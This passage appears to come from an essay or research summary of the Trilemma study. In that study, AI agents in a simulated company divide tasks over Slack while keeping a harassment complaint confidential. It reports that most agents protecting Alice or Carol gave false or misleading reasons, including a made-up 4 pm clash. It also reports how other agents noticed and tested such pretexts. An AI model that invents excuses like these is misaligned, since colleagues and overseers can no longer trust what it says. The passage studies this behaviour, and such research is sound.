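The escape room has a button for checking, but in most work an agent has to notice a reason for doubt and think of a test itself. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives examples from a simulated company. Four employees' agents use Slack to divide two tasks among the employees. Alice and Carol both privately refuse to work with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them must join him. Their agents know this and have instructions to keep it confidential, while the agent of the fourth employee, Dan, keeps asking for reasons.

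Agents in this setting often have good reason to suspect each other. In the main experiment, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to keep Alice or Carol away from Bob gave false or misleading reasons. In 82 runs with stricter confidentiality instructions, a language model reading the agents' messages and private reasoning found 187 cases, spread across 60 runs, in which an agent suspected or concluded that another was being untruthful. This count doesn't measure how often the agents were right. They made 62 per cent of their doubts public on Slack, raised 18 per cent only with their own employee and did nothing visible about the rest.

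A common trigger was an excuse that somebody could easily work around, such as a clash with one proposed meeting time. Offering another time tests that excuse. If the clash is the real obstacle, the offer removes it, but a colleague who is using the clash as a pretext will need a new reason. Something like this happened in a related experiment, where Alice's agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, refused to join Bob, citing a 4 pm appointment that supposedly could not move. When Bob's agent offered a later time, Alice's agent replied that scheduling was not the issue after all. Bob's agent may only have wanted to arrange the meeting, but its offer exposed the pretext.

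In 19 of the 82 runs, Dan's agent considered the possibility that both Alice and Carol were avoiding Bob. One, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, called this "a pattern worth probing". Another, running on Kimi K3, had the same suspicion but decided not to ask, because "that risks flushing out interpersonal stuff in a channel with Bob present". A public question could have harmed Alice and Carol whatever they answered, a risk that the escape room leaves out. A private message to their manager would have carried less of that risk.
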